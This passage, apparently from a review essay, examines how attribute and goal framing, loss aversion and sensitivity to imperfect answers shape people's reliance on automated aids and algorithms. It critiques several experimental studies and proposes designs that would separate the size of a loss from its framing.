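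### Experiments that changed the description

Attribute framing describes a feature of an automated aid favourably or unfavourably, for example as "right 90% of the time" or "wrong 10% of the time". Goal framing describes a task in terms of what people gain by acting or lose by failing to act. In 2005, Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan studied how both kinds of framing affect compliance with automation and reliance on it.

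A more recent experiment on attribute framing found no clear effect. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a simulated automated car on a foggy road. Before each of 16 drives, a screen showed either the system's chance of success or its chance of failure. At medium reliability, for example, the chance of success was given as "relatively high" or the chance of failure as "relatively low". As the car approached a junction, the system suggested braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. A wrong choice could result in hitting a pedestrian.

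Trust averaged 3.56 out of 5 after the failure wording and 3.47 after the success wording (p = .092). The wording did not reliably change how often participants followed the suggestions either. But participants could look at the road, and they chose correctly 98% of the time. They followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions from systems that were right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, which is about what they would have done by ignoring the suggestions and looking for a pedestrian. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about framing when people can't easily see the answer. The analysis also treated the 480 drives as independent, although each person made 16 of them, so the p-value is hard to interpret.

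Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan (2008), in *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*, changed the task's rewards instead. Their 90 participants had no automated aid. They looked at each image for three seconds and decided whether to search it for a hidden target, which a fifth of the images contained. Some looked for weapons in luggage and others for fruit among vegetables. A third group earned or lost a single point whatever the type of answer, but the useful comparison is between these two:

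| Decision | Loss-heavy points | Gain-heavy points |
|---|---|---|
| Search, target present | +50 | +350 |
| Pass, target present | −350 | −50 |
| Search, no target | −24 | −24 |
| Pass, no target | +1 | +1 |

In both groups, searching was worth 400 points more than passing if there was a target and 25 points less if there wasn't, so the best policy for both was to search whenever the chance of a target was above about 6%. Both groups searched too rarely, but the loss-heavy group was more willing to search. This difference remained the next day, when participants no longer saw the points.

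Lacson and colleagues describe the loss-heavy group as risk-seeking, in line with the usual framing effect. However, searching was the safer choice for that group, since they could lose at most 24 points by searching but 350 by passing. For the gain-heavy group, searching was more of a gamble, with 350 points to win. People who disliked risk would have produced the same result.

The loss-heavy group was also worse at telling images with targets from those without (1.94 versus 2.31, on a scale where 0 means guessing). If this carries over to automation, a screener thinking about losses might reopen more of the bags a machine has cleared but be worse at judging which ones to reopen.

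### People who want an exact answer

People can see an aid's errors as losses relative to a perfect answer. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to these errors, so an increase in error from zero to one bothers them more than an increase from ten to eleven. As a result, people prefer a forecaster who is sometimes perfect and sometimes far off to one who is always slightly wrong.

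Suppose someone's displeasure equals the square root of a forecast's error. A forecaster who is always off by one causes a displeasure of 1. Another forecaster, who is exactly right half the time and off by two the other half, has the same average error but causes an average displeasure of about 0.7.

This could make people reject algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. Even the best algorithm is then unlikely to be exactly right, and people may gamble on their own judgement. Dietvorst and Bharti tested this argument in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports that participants chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than to other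 models with the same average performance.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) followed this up with 16 more studies. In one, people rated predictions of dice rolls. Among the 248 who had understood the task, the average rating fell from 3.4 for an exact prediction to −2.0 for one that was off by one, and only a little further, to −2.6, for one that was off by five.

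Another study tested whether such feelings affect the use of a model. The 501 participants predicted the output of a "number machine" 20 times, seeing a model's prediction and the right answer each time. They then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error. For half of the participants, the model was always off by one. For the rest, it was right half the time and off by two otherwise. Both models earned 90 cents on average, but 36% of the first group used the model, compared with 51% of the second. Most participants would have earned more with either model, since their own predictions in the practice rounds were off by 1.77 on average.

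But people don't care only about perfection. When 504 participants chose between a model that was always off by one and a model that was perfect two times in ten but otherwise off by four or eight, 92% chose the first. The bonuses made expected earnings the same for either choice.

None of this involved danger, and choosing the worse option cost participants only a few cents on average. Dietvorst notes that people's feelings about a material outcome may outweigh their feelings about error. The argument also applies mainly to aids that give estimates, because if an aid can only answer yes or no, the most reliable option is also the most likely to be exactly right.

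Where the argument applies, it makes real emergencies harder to study. A flood makes river levels both more dangerous and harder to forecast. An engineer who felt no fear might still reject a forecasting program during the flood because it could no longer give a nearly exact answer.

It is sometimes sensible to prefer a method that is occasionally right over one that usually has a smaller error. Suppose a lifeboat has enough fuel to search within 500 metres of one point. A program that is always two kilometres off will never find the person in the water, while a sailor's guess that is usually ten kilometres off but right one time in five gives the person a one-in-five chance. The same preference would be dangerous when estimating how much oxygen a diver needs, because a large error is fatal and a small one usually isn't.

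A target can have a similar effect. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. If the goal acts as the reference point, both options look like losses, and people may choose the one they think is more likely to reach it. A safety standard that no available aid can meet might therefore lead operators to rely on their own judgement, even though it falls further short.

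### Losses that fall on other people

Many operators use aids to protect other people, such as passengers or patients, but most of the evidence on loss aversion comes from people choosing for themselves. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, had Danish participants choose between gambles for themselves or for someone else. Participants chose similarly for themselves and for others when nobody could lose money, but they took more risk for others when losses were possible.

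In the print-shop example with a €50 gain or loss, removing loss aversion entirely would lower the most the manager would pay for a test print from €36 to €25. Someone who is less loss averse when deciding for others might therefore check an aid less. But gambles with a stranger's money leave out blame and guilt, which could easily make an operator check more.

Only one study directly compares how people under stress treat an AI adviser's advice when choosing for themselves and for a group, and its evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues had participants in Beijing stock quarantine supplies for themselves in one task and for a group in another. In interviews, six of the 12 people in the high-stress condition said they were more inclined to consider advice from NAO, the AI adviser, when choosing for the group. One said the advice on their own supplies "didn't really matter to me". The researchers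 did not see this pattern in the low-stress interviews, but acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two stress conditions.

These participants may have been responding to what they knew rather than to who would bear the loss. People know what they like to eat, but several participants thought NAO would know better what most people need. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing how people choose supplies for themselves with how they choose for one stranger whose tastes they have read about.

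In Liehner and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants handed fewer deliveries to a vehicle that might injure people. But their alternative was a manual option that never failed, while the people stocking supplies had only their own uncertain judgement. Concern for others could raise or lower reliance on automation, depending on which option seems safer for the people affected.

### Described losses and felt ones

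In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 people read about Anna, who asks a chatbot about account security or about wearing a mask. Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted adherence to its advice whether the risk was high or low, but trust based on feeling cared for predicted adherence only when the risk was low. This suggests that danger may change which kind of trust matters, although the risk was Anna's and the participants had nothing to lose themselves.

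The high-risk and low-risk versions of these stories also differed in several ways at once. In the high-risk version of the security story, Anna is in her 60s, someone has tried to break into her account, and her credit card details are in danger. In the low-risk version, she is a college student who has received a general warning. Participants could have been responding to the size of the loss, its likelihood or Anna's age.

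Experience can also change how people weigh probabilities. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, while people who read the odds tended to give such events too much. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare event. If an aid is right 90% of the time, for example, someone who sees ten of its answers has a 35% chance of seeing no errors.

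This could reverse the prediction for the print shop. If the manager treats the 10% chance of an error as 5%, the felt loss from accepting the program's answer falls to 2.9, well below the 6.2 for making the test print. A manager who learned the error rate on the job might therefore skip the test print, while one who read it in a manual might make it. If the program had made an error the day before, the manager who learned on the job might make the test print too.

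An operator in an emergency may also have already lost something. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people who have not come to terms with a loss will accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. A warehouse manager who has lost half the stock to a fire might gamble on a program's untested plan to save the rest. A manager who had accepted the loss and saw anything saved as a gain might check the plan carefully.

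### The size of a loss and its framing

Experiments on risk often change the size and the framing of a loss together. Telling one group that poor performance will prolong the session raises the stakes, but it also gives only that group something to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues also changed both when they used 10-cent gains and losses, because the comparison group had no money at stake.

In the print-shop example, raising the stakes and changing gains into losses have opposite effects on checking. Without probability weighting, a manager who sees only losses wouldn't find the test print worth €8 to avoid a 10% chance of losing €100. If the possible loss doubles to €200, the felt value of avoiding that risk rises from 5.8 to 10.6, and the test print becomes worthwhile. An experimenter who made both changes at once might find no change in checking, even though each had an effect.

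Most studies with real money don't separate the two either. McGuire and Bernkopf used only gains. Shaw compared possible losses of $10 and $40, which varied the size but included no group that could only gain. Adding two groups to Shaw's experiment would separate size from framing:

| | $10 at stake | $40 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Loss frame | Receive $50, lose $10 for a low score | Receive $50, lose $40 for a low score |
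| Gain frame | Receive $40, earn $10 for a high score | Receive $10, earn $40 for a high score |

In both frames, everyone who scored well would leave with $50. Those who scored badly would leave with $40 if $10 was at stake and with $10 if $40 was at stake. If people intervened equally often in both frames but more often with $40 at stake, the size of the loss would explain Shaw's result. If the larger sum made a difference only in the loss frame, loss aversion would be a better explanation.
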